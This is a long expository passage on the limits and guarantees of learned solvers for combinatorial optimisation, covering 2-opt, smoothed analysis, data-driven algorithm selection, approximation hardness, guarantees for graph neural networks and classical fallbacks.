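A user who chose by worst-case ratio would take Christofides–Serdyukov and get tours about 5% longer than necessary on ordinary maps. Here the user can combine the two algorithms by starting 2-opt from a Christofides–Serdyukov tour. Since 2-opt only ever shortens a tour, the ratio of 1.5 still holds.

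For cities in the plane, the 2-opt ratio grows much more slowly, in proportion to $\log n/\log\log n$, while the nearest-neighbour ratio still grows like $\log n$.

### Adding a little noise to the worst case

The worst case for 2-opt may depend on distances that line up in a very particular way. Smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng introduced in 2001, tests for this. An adversary chooses the instance $x$, random noise $g$ then shifts it slightly, and the analysis takes the average over the noise:

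$$\text{smoothed ratio} = \max_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{g}\left[\frac{c_A(x+g)}{c^*(x+g)}\right]$$

With no noise this is the worst case. With so much noise that nothing is left of $x$, it is an average case.

Englert, Röglin and Vöcking applied the idea to 2-opt in 2007. They showed that, on some maps in the plane, 2-opt can make exponentially many improving moves before it stops. They then let the adversary choose a separate probability density for each city in the unit square, with no density above a limit $\phi$. When $\phi = 1$, each city's position is uniformly distributed over the whole square, and when $\phi = 100$, the adversary can confine each city to a square of side 0.1.

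The expected number of moves is then at most about $n^{4.33}\phi^{2.67}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. This bound is polynomial, so the exponential examples must be sensitive to small changes in the input. But it is too loose to predict how many moves 2-opt will make. For 10,000 cities it allows more than $10^{17}$ moves even when $\phi = 1$, while in practice the number of moves is roughly proportional to the number of cities.

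The same paper shows that the expected ratio is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\phi}$, however many cities there are. Künnemann and Manthey later improved this to a constant times $\log(1/\sigma)$ for Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. They also showed that noise stops helping when $\sigma$ is no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$, the typical distance between neighbours on a uniform map, because the adversary can still force a ratio of order $\log n/\log\log n$. Errors of a few metres in customers' addresses therefore don't prevent such ratios when the customers live a kilometre apart.

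The model also assumes that each city's position shifts independently. This assumption fails when, for example, twenty customers live in one apartment block, because an error in their shared address shifts all twenty positions together.

These bounds on the ratio hold for every tour that no 2-opt move can shorten, so they cover any neural solver that ends by running 2-opt to completion, whatever its network does beforehand. They are not evidence that the network's contribution is robust. The same argument cannot prove a smoothed bound for a network used alone, because its tours need not satisfy any local optimality condition.

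### Choosing an algorithm from sample instances

Data-driven algorithm design starts from the situation of a firm with past instances and a solver that has adjustable settings. Gupta and Roughgarden set out the theory in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection* (2016). One of their examples is a greedy rule for independent set on graphs whose nodes have weights. It ranks node $v$ by

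$$\frac{w(v)}{(1+\deg(v))^{\rho}}$$

and goes down the ranking, adding each node that has no neighbour in the set so far. With $\rho = 0$ only the weight counts, and larger values penalise nodes with many neighbours. The firm draws $m$ instances from its distribution $D$, tries out different values of $\rho$, and keeps the one with the best average.

With so many values of $\rho$ to choose from, one of them may do well on the sample by luck. The theory bounds this risk of overfitting by counting how many different behaviours the rule can have. Two nodes swap places in the ranking at no more than one value of $\rho$, so on a graph of 1,000 nodes the ranking changes at most 499,500 times as $\rho$ increases, and on $m$ such graphs there are at most about $499{,}500\,m$ changes in total.

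To fit any pattern of good and bad results on $m$ graphs, the rule would need $2^m$ different behaviours, and at $m = 24$ this is already more than the number available. The largest $m$ for which a family can fit every pattern is its pseudo-dimension $d$, here at most about 23. For any family with pseudo-dimension $d$ and costs between 0 and $H$, a sample of

$$m \ \ge\ K\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\left(d + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

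instances is enough, where $K$ is a universal constant. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average cost on the sample is then within $\varepsilon$ of the expected cost on $D$ for every setting simultaneously. The best setting on the sample is therefore within $2\varepsilon$ of the best in the family.

Balcan and others have extended this to many kinds of algorithm. In *Learning to Branch* (2018), Balcan, Dick, Sandholm and Vitercik study branch and bound, where the setting is the weight given to each rule for choosing the next split. They prove that a good weight can make the search tree exponentially smaller.

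A simpler version of the bound, for a finite list of settings, shows how much it leaves out. Suppose the firm tries 1,000 settings on 10,000 instances and caps each gap at 100%. With 95% confidence, all 1,000 sample averages are within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 \times 1{,}000/0.05)}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 2.3\%$$

of the true averages, in percentage points. A setting that fails completely on one instance in 1,000 raises its expected gap by 0.1 points, far too little for this bound to detect. Detecting it would take about 5.3 million instances. The cap also hides how bad the failures are, since a gap of 900% counts as 100%.

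The bound also applies only to $D$, and it compares the chosen algorithm only with other members of the family. If every value of $\rho$ does badly on $D$, the firm will learn this but won't have a good algorithm.

For neural networks the bound is much weaker, because the pseudo-dimension grows with the number of weights. A network with a million weights may need many millions of training instances before the formula gives a useful bound. Testing the finished network on fresh instances avoids this problem, because only one setting of the weights is being tested. With 10,000 fresh instances, the same calculation gives a bound of 1.4 points regardless of the network's size, but this bound still applies only to the mean on $D$.

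### What no efficient algorithm can guarantee

For independent set, returning a single node gives a solution within a factor of $n$ of the optimum, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much better in the worst case unless P = NP. Håstad, and later Zuckerman under the weaker assumption that P ≠ NP, showed that no such algorithm can guarantee a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. It is NP-hard even to tell graphs with an independent set of at least $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ nodes from graphs where the largest has at most $n^{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a million nodes, these sizes are about 251,000 and 4.

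Part of the reason is that independent set magnifies small errors. Suppose an algorithm always finds an independent set at least half as large as the largest one. Take a graph $G$ whose largest independent set has $\alpha$ nodes, replace each node with a copy of $G$, and, wherever two original nodes shared an edge, connect every node in one copy to every node in the other. The largest independent set of the new graph has $\alpha^2$ nodes, so the algorithm finds one with at least $\alpha^2/2$.

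These nodes lie in some number $p$ of copies, with at most $q$ nodes in each, and $pq \ge \alpha^2/2$. The $p$ copies correspond to an independent set of $G$, and so do the $q$ nodes within one copy. The larger of the two has at least $\alpha/\sqrt{2}$ nodes, or 71% of the optimum. Applying the construction twice gives 84%, and three times gives 92%. A guarantee of one half would therefore give guarantees as close to 100% as desired, all in polynomial time. The PCP theorem of 1992 implies that some fixed percentage below 100 is NP-hard to guarantee, so guaranteeing one half, or any other constant fraction, is NP-hard too.

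This result relies on graphs whose nodes have very many neighbours. Halldórsson and Radhakrishnan proved in the 1990s that minimum-degree greedy always finds at least $3/(\Delta+2)$ of the optimum if no node has more than $\Delta$ neighbours. This guarantee is 60% for the graphs in the dispute over physics-inspired networks, where each node has three neighbours.

An approximation ratio also depends on how one states the objective. The nodes outside an independent set form a vertex cover, a set that touches every edge, so finding the largest independent set is the same task as finding the smallest vertex cover. Simple algorithms guarantee a vertex cover at most twice the smallest, but this doesn't guarantee a large independent set. If the smallest cover has 500 of 1,000 nodes, the guarantee allows a cover with all 1,000, which leaves an empty independent set when the largest has 500 nodes.

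Maximum cut has an exact threshold. In 1995 Goemans and Williamson gave each node a vector of length 1 and chose the vectors to maximise the sum, over all edges, of

$$\frac{1 - \cos\theta}{2}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors at the edge's two ends. Semidefinite programming does this efficiently. An ordinary split of the graph corresponds to giving one group a vector and the other group its opposite, so the maximum is at least the size of the best cut. The algorithm then draws a random plane through the origin and separates the nodes by the side on which their vectors lie. An edge crosses the cut with probability $\theta/\pi$. Compared with the edge's term in the sum, this is worst at an angle of about 134°:

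$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{\theta/\pi}{(1-\cos\theta)/2} \approx 0.878$$

On average the cut therefore has at least 87.8% of the optimal number of edges.

Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell connected the ratio 0.878 for maximum cut to the Unique Games Conjecture in 2004. A unique game has variables that take values from a finite set, and constraints on pairs of variables. In each constraint, the value of either variable determines the only acceptable value of the other. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find by guessing the value of one variable and working out the rest. But Khot conjectured in 2002 that, for any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the constraints can be satisfied together from games in which at most $\delta$ can, once the set of values is large enough. If the conjecture is true,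 no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better ratio than 0.878 for maximum cut unless P = NP.

OpenAI's AI system proved the unique games conjecture in October 2026, and the proof checker Lean has verified a version of the proof. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the conjecture implies that, for a whole range of problems, doing even slightly better than semidefinite programming is NP-hard. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also lists direct proofs for maximum cut and for vertex cover, where no fixed approximation factor below two is possible. These proofs don't use unique games, so the two thresholds no longer depend on the long proof of the conjecture.

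The TSP in the plane, by contrast, has approximation schemes, which Arora and Mitchell found independently in the 1990s. For any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, such a scheme gives a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees a ratio of $1+\varepsilon$. Arora's version divides the square into smaller and smaller cells, as Karp's algorithm does, but allows the tour to cross each boundary only at a limited number of evenly spaced points. Dynamic programming finds the best such tour. A random shift of the whole grid keeps the expected detour to these points small on every map, even when all the cities are clustered in one small area. The running time is about $n(\log n)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$, which makes a 1% guarantee impractical. LKH-3 has no such guarantee but is far more useful in practice.

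| Problem | Best guarantee in polynomial time | What is NP-hard |
|---|---|---|
| TSP in the plane | $1+\varepsilon$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ | The exact optimum |
| Metric TSP | $3/2 - 2\times10^{-30}$ | Below $123/122$ |
| Vertex cover | 2 | Any fixed factor below 2 |
| Maximum cut | 0.878 of the optimum | Any fixed fraction above 0.878 |
| Independent set | Within a factor slightly below $n$ | Within $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ |

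All these limits assume that P ≠ NP. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, points out that none of OpenAI's October results brings a proof of that any closer. Szeider notes that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis removed the premise from every lower bound that relied on it. The results in the table never used the hypothesis, so they are unaffected.

### From algorithms to trained networks

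These limits do not obviously apply to neural networks, because they concern the time an algorithm takes on an instance, and a network is trained beforehand. Training could last for years and use millions of instances that exact solvers had already solved. The weights could then store information that no fast algorithm could compute when the instance arrives.

A single network with fixed weights that runs in polynomial time on instances of every size is a polynomial-time algorithm, with the weights as constants in its program. If P ≠ NP, it can't solve an NP-hard problem on every instance. But users often train a new network, possibly a larger one, for each instance size. P ≠ NP doesn't rule out that, for each size, some set of weights solves every instance.

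The right model for this is a family of circuits. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates for inputs of one size. A network that stores its numbers with limited precision is equivalent to a circuit, because gates can carry out every multiplication and addition. P/poly is the class of yes-or-no questions that circuits of polynomial size can answer, with a separate circuit for each input size and no limit on how long it takes to find them. For example, if the answer depends only on the input's size, each circuit needs to store just one bit, even when no program could compute those bits.

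The assumption needed is therefore that NP is not contained in P/poly. It is stronger than P ≠ NP, but Karp and Lipton gave a good reason to believe it in 1980:

1. Consider statements of the form "for every $x$ there is a $y$ such that $\varphi(x,y)$", where $\varphi$ is easy to check. For example, for every choice of ten road closures there is still a tour shorter than 500 km.
2. Suppose small circuits could answer every question in NP. For a given $x$, one could ask whether a suitable $y$ starts with 0, then ask about its next bit, and so on. A slightly larger circuit $C$ would thus produce $y$ from $x$.
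3. The statement would then be equivalent to "there is a small circuit $C$ such that for every $x$, $\varphi(x, C(x))$".

Complexity theorists build the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite hierarchy of harder and harder questions, by alternating the phrases "for every" and "there is". If every question of the form "for every, there is" could be restated in the form "there is, for every", the whole hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Most complexity theorists consider this almost as unlikely as P = NP.

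Under this assumption, the limits in the table also apply to networks. Each hardness result comes with a fast translation of logical formulas into graphs or maps. If a polynomial-size network beat 0.878 on every graph of each size, the translation followed by the network would be a small circuit for satisfiability. Sampling many solutions doesn't help, because for each input size some fixed choice of the random numbers would work for all inputs. Adding a search doesn't help either, unless it runs for more than polynomial time.

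Nobody is close to proving the assumption. The blog Computational Complexity explains that P ≠ NP is so hard to prove because one would have to show that "every possible set of weights would fail" on a problem such as finding a large clique. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that only add and multiply. According to the same blog, ordinary circuits could be much more powerful, so the result doesn't settle whether NP has small ones.

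### Which distributions are hard

Under the circuit assumption, every polynomial-size network fails on some instance at infinitely many instance sizes. The assumption doesn't determine whether 1,000 nodes is one of those sizes, or whether a billion weights would be enough to solve every instance of that size.

It does lead to a stronger conclusion than one bad instance per network. For any polynomial limit on network size, there are distributions on which every network within the limit succeeds less than 1% of the time, where success means finding a solution within the forbidden ratio. Suppose instead that for every distribution some network succeeded at least 1% of the time. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, one random mixture of networks would then succeed with probability at least 1% on each individual instance. Draw $69n$ networks from this mixture, where $n$ is now the instance's length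 in bits, and keep the best solution. The chance that all of them fail on a given instance is

$$0.99^{69n} < 2^{-n}$$

There are at most $2^n$ instances, so some set of $69n$ networks includes, for every instance, at least one network that solves it. Combined, these networks would form a single polynomial-size network that never fails, which the assumption rules out.

So no amount of retraining would help on such a distribution. But we can't tell from the argument which distribution it is, and perhaps nobody could ever draw an instance from it. In 1995 Impagliazzo gave the name Heuristica to a possible world in which NP-hard problems have hard instances, but any efficient process for generating instances almost always produces easy ones. Nobody has ruled out that we live in Heuristica, though modern cryptography works only if we don't. Even if we don't, the hard distributions may be ones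 that cryptographers design, with nothing in common with a delivery firm's orders.

Learned solvers can therefore do very well on a particular distribution without contradicting any of these theorems. Tabu search reached 99.9% of the best known cut on random graphs in MaxCut-Bench, far above 0.878, because those graphs are very different from the ones a hardness proof constructs from a formula.

The hardness theorems also don't make every failure unavoidable. On 50-city maps with tight clusters, even the network trained on generated maps had a gap of 70% on the worst 1% of instances, while Christofides and Serdyukov's algorithm guarantees a gap of at most 50% on every such map. Arora's scheme implies that for any fixed $\varepsilon$ there are polynomial-size networks with a ratio of $1+\varepsilon$ on every map in the plane, though training might not find them.

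## Networks with proved approximation ratios, and their limits

Researchers have proved approximation ratios for several kinds of neural network, but such proofs can establish different things. A proof may show that a network of a certain design could, with suitable weights, match an algorithm that has a guaranteed ratio. It may show that training finds such weights. Or it may show that the trained network keeps the guarantee on every input, including inputs unlike its training data.

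Most of the published theorems show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. For example, Zhang and colleagues constructed weights by hand that let BERT solve all their logic puzzles, but training did not find such weights.

### Networks that see only a neighbourhood

A message-passing network is a graph neural network whose nodes exchange information with their neighbours in rounds. After $R$ rounds, a node's output depends only on the part of the graph within $R$ edges of it. Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2019), in *Approximation Ratios of Graph Neural Networks for Combinatorial Problems*, pointed out that distributed local algorithms work the same way. In these algorithms, each computer in a network exchanges messages with its neighbours for a fixed number of rounds and then computes its output. They proved that the two can solve the same problems if no node has more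 than a fixed number $\Delta$ of neighbours and the nodes' starting information takes only finitely many values. Theorems about distributed algorithms, some of them from the 1980s, therefore apply to message-passing networks.

Their most powerful design numbers the connections at each node, so that a node can send a different message along each one. At the start, a node knows only how many neighbours it has. Take a cycle of six nodes and number the connections so that 1 always leads clockwise and 2 anticlockwise. Every node then receives the same messages in every round, so all six nodes give the same output, however many rounds there are. This is costly for four problems:

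- Independent set: the network can select only all the nodes, which is invalid, or none, although the best set has three.
- Vertex cover: it must select all six nodes, although three are enough.
- Dominating set: it must select all six, although two opposite nodes are enough.
- Matching, which is to choose as many edges as possible with no node in common: it can select only all the edges, which is invalid, or none, although three are possible.

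Sato and colleagues prove that the best ratio these networks can guarantee is 2 for vertex cover and $\Delta+1$ for dominating set, which is 3 on a cycle. They cannot guarantee any ratio for matching. For dominating set, no such network does better in the worst case than selecting every node, which already achieves $\Delta+1$ because each node can cover only itself and at most $\Delta$ neighbours.

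These limits hold even if P = NP and each node has unlimited computation between rounds. An ordinary algorithm solves maximum matching in polynomial time, although the paper lists the problem as NP-hard. The network fails at it because the nodes cannot coordinate.

Extra information about the graph can improve the approximation ratio. One example is a weak 2-colouring, in which each node has one of two colours and at least one neighbour of the other colour. A search through the whole graph finds such a colouring in linear time. If the nodes know their colours, the best ratio becomes $(\Delta+1)/2$ for both dominating set and matching.

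The positive results show only that suitable weights exist. The negative ones apply to every network of this type, however well it is trained.

Giving each node a random starting number also breaks the symmetry, but each node still receives information only from its own neighbourhood. After ten rounds on a cycle of 100 or 101 nodes, that neighbourhood is a row of 21 nodes, which looks the same in both graphs. The network therefore can't distinguish the two cycles, although only the 100-node cycle can be split into two alternating independent sets.

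In a one-round rule for the 100-node cycle, each node joins the independent set if its random number is lower than both its neighbours' numbers. Each node joins with probability 1/3, so the set has about 33 nodes out of a possible 50. More rounds can improve this, but ten rounds can't reliably produce all 50. A set of 50 contains every second node, so it must include both node 1 and node 51 or neither. After ten rounds, the decisions at these two nodes depend on separate random numbers, so they will sometimes differ.

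### The half-optimal barrier

On long cycles, the shortfall shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. On random graphs whose nodes have many neighbours, it doesn't. Gamarnik (2023), in *Barriers for the performance of graph neural networks*, wrote about this in response to the dispute over physics-inspired networks. In a random graph with $n$ nodes that each have $d$ neighbours, the largest independent set has about

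$$\frac{2\ln d}{d}\,n$$

nodes when $d$ is large, and a simple greedy algorithm finds about half as many. According to Gamarnik's theorem, a message-passing network with a fixed number of rounds can't do better than half either, whatever update rules it uses.

The barrier comes from the overlap gap property. Gamarnik and Sudan had proved that if two independent sets in such a graph are both larger than about 85% of the optimum, they share either a large number of nodes or a small number, but never a number in between. A rough version of the argument goes as follows:

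1. Run the network with a random starting number at each node, and record the independent set it finds.
2. Replace the starting numbers with new ones, one at a time, and run the network again after each change. A change can affect only the nodes within $R$ steps, so the set changes by only a few nodes each time.
3. When every number is new, the network's random choices are unrelated to the original ones, so the last set shares few nodes with the first.
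4. The overlap with the first set has gone from complete to small in tiny steps, so at some stage it was in the forbidden range. The sets all have about the same size, so that size can't be above 85% of the optimum.

Rahman and Virág lowered this limit to one half by comparing many sets at once. *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021), an earlier overview by the same author, explains that the method applies to any algorithm whose output is stable under small changes to its input. It reports no known example of a random problem that appears to be hard but lacks such a gap. Maximum cut on ordinary random graphs probably has no gap, and known algorithms come very close to the optimum there. When each edge joins four nodes instead of two, the gap exists and limits what stable algorithms can achieve.

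One condition of Gamarnik's theorem is that the number of rounds stays fixed as the graph grows. In a random graph with a million nodes and three neighbours per node, about 20 rounds are enough to reach nearly every node, so the theorem gives little information about a 20-layer network on that graph.

The barrier also requires each node to have many neighbours. The graphs in the dispute had only three or five per node, and the improved network got far above one half on those with three. The barrier therefore can't explain why greedy did better on those with five. Gamarnik notes that proving a gap for such small numbers would need sharper mathematics.

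The argument also requires update rules that don't depend on the particular graph. Otherwise each node's rule could contain the right decision for that node. The Amazon researchers trained their network separately on each graph, so its weights may carry information from one end of the graph to the other. The theorem therefore probably doesn't cover their method. It applies more clearly to a network that is trained on many graphs and then solves new ones.

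The theorem does not cover networks whose depth grows with the graph, networks with attention between all pairs of nodes, or networks followed by a global search. These solvers may still not beat one half. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm does so on these graphs when $d$ is large, although a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

### Networks that imitate an approximation algorithm

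A network that can run for as many rounds as it needs can follow a classical algorithm step by step. He and Vitercik (2025) designed a network to do this in *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*. One of the algorithms it imitates finds a low-weight vertex cover in a graph with weighted nodes. Each edge $e$ has a value $y_e$, which counts towards the weight of both its end nodes. The algorithm raises these values until those on the edges at some node add up to the node's weight. It then adds that node to the cover and freezes the values on its edges. It repeats this until the cover touches every edge.

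The payments at a node never exceed its cost, and any cover touches each edge at least once, so every cover costs at least $\sum_e y_e$. The payments at each chosen node add up exactly to its cost, and each payment counts at most twice. Therefore

$$\sum_e y_e \ \le\ \text{optimal cost} \ \le\ \text{cost of the algorithm's cover} \ \le\ 2\sum_e y_e$$

and the approximation ratio is 2.

The network computes how far each edge's payment can rise by taking a minimum over the edge's end nodes, then adds up the payments on each node's edges. He and Vitercik prove that, with suitable weights, an eight-layer version applied repeatedly reproduces every intermediate number in the algorithm, so some choice of weights gives the network the algorithm's approximation ratio.

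For each problem, the network trained on 1,000 graphs of 16 nodes, learning from both the algorithm's steps and the optimal solutions. The table gives the average cost of the network's solutions divided by the cost of the algorithm's, so a value below 1 means the network did better. In set cover, the task is to choose sets with the lowest total cost that together contain every element. In hitting set, it is to choose elements with the lowest total cost such that every set contains at least one of them.

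| Problem | 16 nodes | 1,024 nodes | 1,024 nodes, trained only on optimal solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex cover | 0.943 | 0.957 | 1.095 |
| Set cover | 0.979 | 0.913 | 1.006 |
| Hitting set | 0.989 | 1.027 | 1.256 |

Learning the algorithm's steps clearly helped the network handle larger graphs. On four unfamiliar kinds of graph, its vertex covers were better on average than the algorithm's, though at 1,024 nodes the advantage on star-shaped graphs was only 0.2%. Its hitting sets on unfamiliar graphs of that size were 0.5% and 1.4% worse than the algorithm's.

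A network with the weights from the theorem would score exactly 1 in every test. The trained network scored better, which is evidence that training found different weights, for which nobody has proved a ratio. Its average of 0.957 doesn't rule out a graph on which the trained network's cover is far larger than twice the optimum.

Qian, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Approximate Uniform Facility Location via Graph Neural Networks*, also build the ideas of an approximation algorithm into a message-passing network. The problem is to choose which depots to open when all of them cost the same. They prove approximation guarantees for the network and train it without solved instances. In their experiments, its solutions were better than those of standard approximation algorithms and closer to those of integer programming.

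Even when suitable weights exist, the network may have to be very large. *Provably Good Solutions to the Knapsack Problem via Neural Networks* (Hertrich and Skutella, 2020) studies how to choose the most profitable set of items that fits in a knapsack of limited capacity. Its network processes one item at a time, following a dynamic programme that records the smallest total item weight needed to reach each total profit. A network of depth four finds the optimum if its width is proportional to the square of the optimal profit. This width is on the order of a million for a profit of 1,000, but no computer could store the network if the profits were 20-digit numbers.

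Rounding the profits reduces the size. With $n$ items, a network of depth five and width $w$ guarantees a fraction of the optimum of at least

$$1 - K\,\frac{n^2}{\sqrt{w}}$$

for some constant $K$. If $K$ were 1, guaranteeing 99% with 100 items would take a width of $10^{12}$. These theorems concern only the size a network needs, and leave open whether training would find the weights.

### Message passing as semidefinite programming

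Goemans and Williamson's algorithm for maximum cut gives each node a vector of length 1 and tries to make the vectors of neighbouring nodes point in opposite directions. Yau, Karalias and colleagues (2023), in *Are Graph Neural Networks Optimal Approximation Algorithms?*, observed that message passing can do this. In each round, every node moves its vector away from the sum of its neighbours' vectors and then rescales it to length 1:

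$$v_i \ \leftarrow\ \frac{v_i - \eta\sum_{j \in N(i)} v_j}{\big\|v_i - \eta\sum_{j \in N(i)} v_j\big\|}$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of node $i$, and $\eta$ is the step size. The OptGNN network replaces this fixed rule with a learned matrix in each layer. A random plane then divides the nodes into two groups, as in the original algorithm.

The same approach works for all problems that ask for values satisfying as many constraints as possible, such as satisfying the most clauses in a formula. Raghavendra showed in 2008 that semidefinite programming gives the best possible ratio for every such problem if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. Yau and colleagues assumed the conjecture in 2023. OpenAI's AI system proved it in October 2026, so Raghavendra's result now depends only on P ≠ NP.

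Yau and colleagues prove that some choice of weights brings OptGNN within $\varepsilon$ of the semidefinite optimum. The proof uses vectors with $\Phi$ entries and a number of layers proportional to $\Phi^4/\varepsilon^4$, where $\Phi$ measures the size of the instance. For $\Phi = 1{,}000$, $\Phi^4$ alone is a trillion. The networks they trained use much shorter vectors, for which finding the best arrangement is NP-hard, so the theorem doesn't cover those networks.

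Yau and colleagues also prove that, with polynomially many training instances, the weights that do best on those instances have nearly the same average loss on new instances from the same distribution. But the proof assumes that training has found the best weights, and they acknowledge that it can't explain why ordinary training works. The result also covers only the average over one distribution.

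OptGNN does well on familiar kinds of graph. On each collection of these graphs, its cuts were on average within 1.1% of what Gurobi found in eight seconds, and its vertex covers were within 3.1%. It did much worse on random formulas with 100 variables and 400 clauses, where it left an average of 4.46 clauses unsatisfied after a hundredth of a second. WalkSAT, a classical local search, left 0.94 in the same time.

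The researchers also tested vertex-cover networks on kinds of graph the networks hadn't been trained on. On graphs of scientific collaborations, a network trained on such graphs found covers with 67.52 nodes on average. Most networks trained on other graphs averaged between 68 and 71, but one trained on small Barabási–Albert graphs averaged 74.15, worse than the 71.74 of a simple greedy algorithm. On protein graphs, training on other kinds of graph raised the average from 25.29 nodes to as many as 28.60.

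OptGNN's vectors can also give an upper bound on the largest possible cut. This bound is valid for any network weights, but poor weights can make it too loose to be useful. On random graphs with 100 nodes and 1,000 edges, it was about 20 edges looser than the bound from a standard semidefinite solver, but took 0.02 seconds to compute instead of 0.5.

### A guarantee that holds for any weights

Karalias and Loukas (2020), in *Erdős Goes Neural*, use the probabilistic method, which Paul Erdős pioneered, to get another guarantee that still holds after training. The method proves that something exists by showing that a random choice produces it with positive probability. For example, if a coin flip assigns each node of a graph to one of two groups, half the edges cross between the groups on average, so some split cuts at least half of them.

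Their network gives each node $i$ a probability $p_i$ of belonging to a random set $S$. Let $f(S) \ge 0$ be the cost of the set, and let $\beta$ be a penalty larger than any possible cost. Training minimises

$$\ell = \mathbb{E}[f(S)] + \beta\,P(S \text{ is invalid})$$

This is the average of a penalised cost, equal to $f(S)$ for a valid set and $f(S)+\beta$ for an invalid one. By Markov's inequality, the penalised cost is at least $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\ell/\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon \le \beta$, any set whose penalised cost is below $\varepsilon$ must be valid, so

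$$P\big(S \text{ is valid and } f(S) < \varepsilon\big) \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{\ell}{\varepsilon}$$

If $\ell < \beta$, there is a valid set with cost at most $\ell$, because some set must do at least as well as the average.

The program can find such a set deterministically. For each node in turn, it computes the expected penalised cost with the node in the set and with the node left out. The current expectation is a weighted average of these two numbers, so at least one of them is no higher than the current expectation, and the program chooses that option. Once it has decided on every node, the penalised cost is still at most $\ell$.

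Take the problem of finding a large clique, a set of nodes that are all connected to one another. Let A, B and C form a triangle, and let D be connected only to C. The graph has four edges, so let the cost be 4 minus the number of edges within the set, and let $\beta = 5$. Suppose the network gives A, B and C a probability of 0.9 and D a probability of 0.1. The expected number of edges within the set is $3 \times 0.81 + 0.09 = 2.52$. The set is invalid only if it contains A and D or B and D, which has a probability of at most $2 \times 0.09 = 0.18$. The loss is therefore at most

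$$4 - 2.52 + 5 \times 0.18 = 2.38$$

Some clique must then have at least $4 - 2.38 = 1.62$ edges. A clique with more than one edge has at least three, so the graph must contain a triangle. If the network had given every node a probability of 0.5, the same calculation would give $4 - 1 + 5 \times 0.5 = 5.5$. This is more than $\beta$, so it would not prove that the graph contains a triangle.

The guarantee applies to every graph and any weights, but its strength depends on the loss on that graph, and training isn't guaranteed to make the loss low on unfamiliar graphs. The guarantee is also not an approximation ratio. In the example, a low loss proves that a triangle exists but doesn't rule out a larger clique.

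Karalias and Loukas tested their network on artificial graphs built to be hard. It always returned a valid clique, whereas two networks trained with more standard losses returned invalid sets on over three quarters of a collection of Twitter graphs. On hard graphs of up to about 500 nodes, its cliques averaged 79.9% of the optimum, and those of a greedy heuristic averaged 81.6%. On graphs up to three times as large, the network's average fell to 73.5%, while the heuristic's was 82.9%. The heuristic took 0.35 seconds per graph and the network took 6.68.

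## Fallbacks and certificates that limit the damage of a bad prediction

A learned solver can have a guarantee even if nobody can prove anything about its network, but the guarantee has to come from the surrounding code.

### Keeping the better of two answers

The simplest safeguard is to run a classical algorithm on the same instance and keep the better solution. If the network returns a tour of length $c_N$ and an algorithm with approximation ratio $\rho$ returns one of length $c_A$, then

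$$\min(c_N, c_A) \ \le\ c_A \ \le\ \rho\, c^*$$

With Christofides and Serdyukov's algorithm as the fallback, the returned tour is at most 50% longer than the shortest possible tour on every metric instance. The program must also check that the network's tour visits every city exactly once. If it doesn't, or if the network runs out of time or memory, the program returns the classical tour.

The guarantee comes entirely from the classical algorithm and would hold even if the network were replaced by a program that ordered the cities at random. The network is therefore worth running only if it often finds the shorter tour. The results of FrontierCO suggest that this may be rare when the fallback is strong.

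On one processor, running both takes the sum of their times. The classical algorithm may be the slower of the two on large maps, because pairing up cities optimally takes roughly cubic time in the worst case. A firm that needs a faster answer could skip the pairing and walk twice along every link of the spanning tree, which is much faster but guarantees only a ratio of 2.

### A lower bound for the instance at hand

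Suppose the neural tour is 130 km long and the Christofides tour is 118 km, so the program returns the Christofides tour. The ratio of 3/2 alone guarantees only that no tour is shorter than $118/1.5 \approx 79$ km. If the program can also prove that no tour is shorter than 100 km, the returned tour is at most 18% longer than the optimal one. The true gap may be smaller. If the optimal tour is 110 km, the gap is about 7%, and the 18% figure is higher because the 100 km bound is below the optimal length.

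Held and Karp showed in 1970 how to compute good bounds of this kind. Their method sets one city aside, connects the others with a minimum spanning tree, and then links the remaining city to its two nearest neighbours. The result is called the minimum 1-tree. Every tour is a 1-tree, because removing one city from a tour leaves a path that connects all the others, so no tour is shorter than the minimum 1-tree.

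The minimum 1-tree is usually much shorter than the optimal tour, because some cities have three or more links and others only one. Held and Karp therefore give each city $i$ a number $\theta_i$, its multiplier, and add it to the length of every link at that city. A tour has exactly two links at each city, so every tour becomes longer by the same amount, $2\sum_i \theta_i$. Subtracting this amount again gives

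$$\text{HK}(\theta) \ =\ \min_{T}\sum_{(i,j)\in T}\big(d_{ij}+\theta_i+\theta_j\big)\ -\ 2\sum_i \theta_i \ \le\ c^*$$

where $T$ ranges over all 1-trees. This holds for any multipliers. To improve the bound, Held and Karp's procedure raises the multiplier of any city with too many links, lowers that of any city with only one, and repeats.

*Learning Lagrangian Multipliers for the Travelling Salesman Problem* (Parjadis, Cappart and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with five cities and an optimal tour of length 62. Without multipliers, the minimum 1-tree gives a lower bound of 50. In that 1-tree, one city has four links and two cities have one link each. Assigning a multiplier of 4 to the city with four links and −2 to each city with one link raises the bound to 59.

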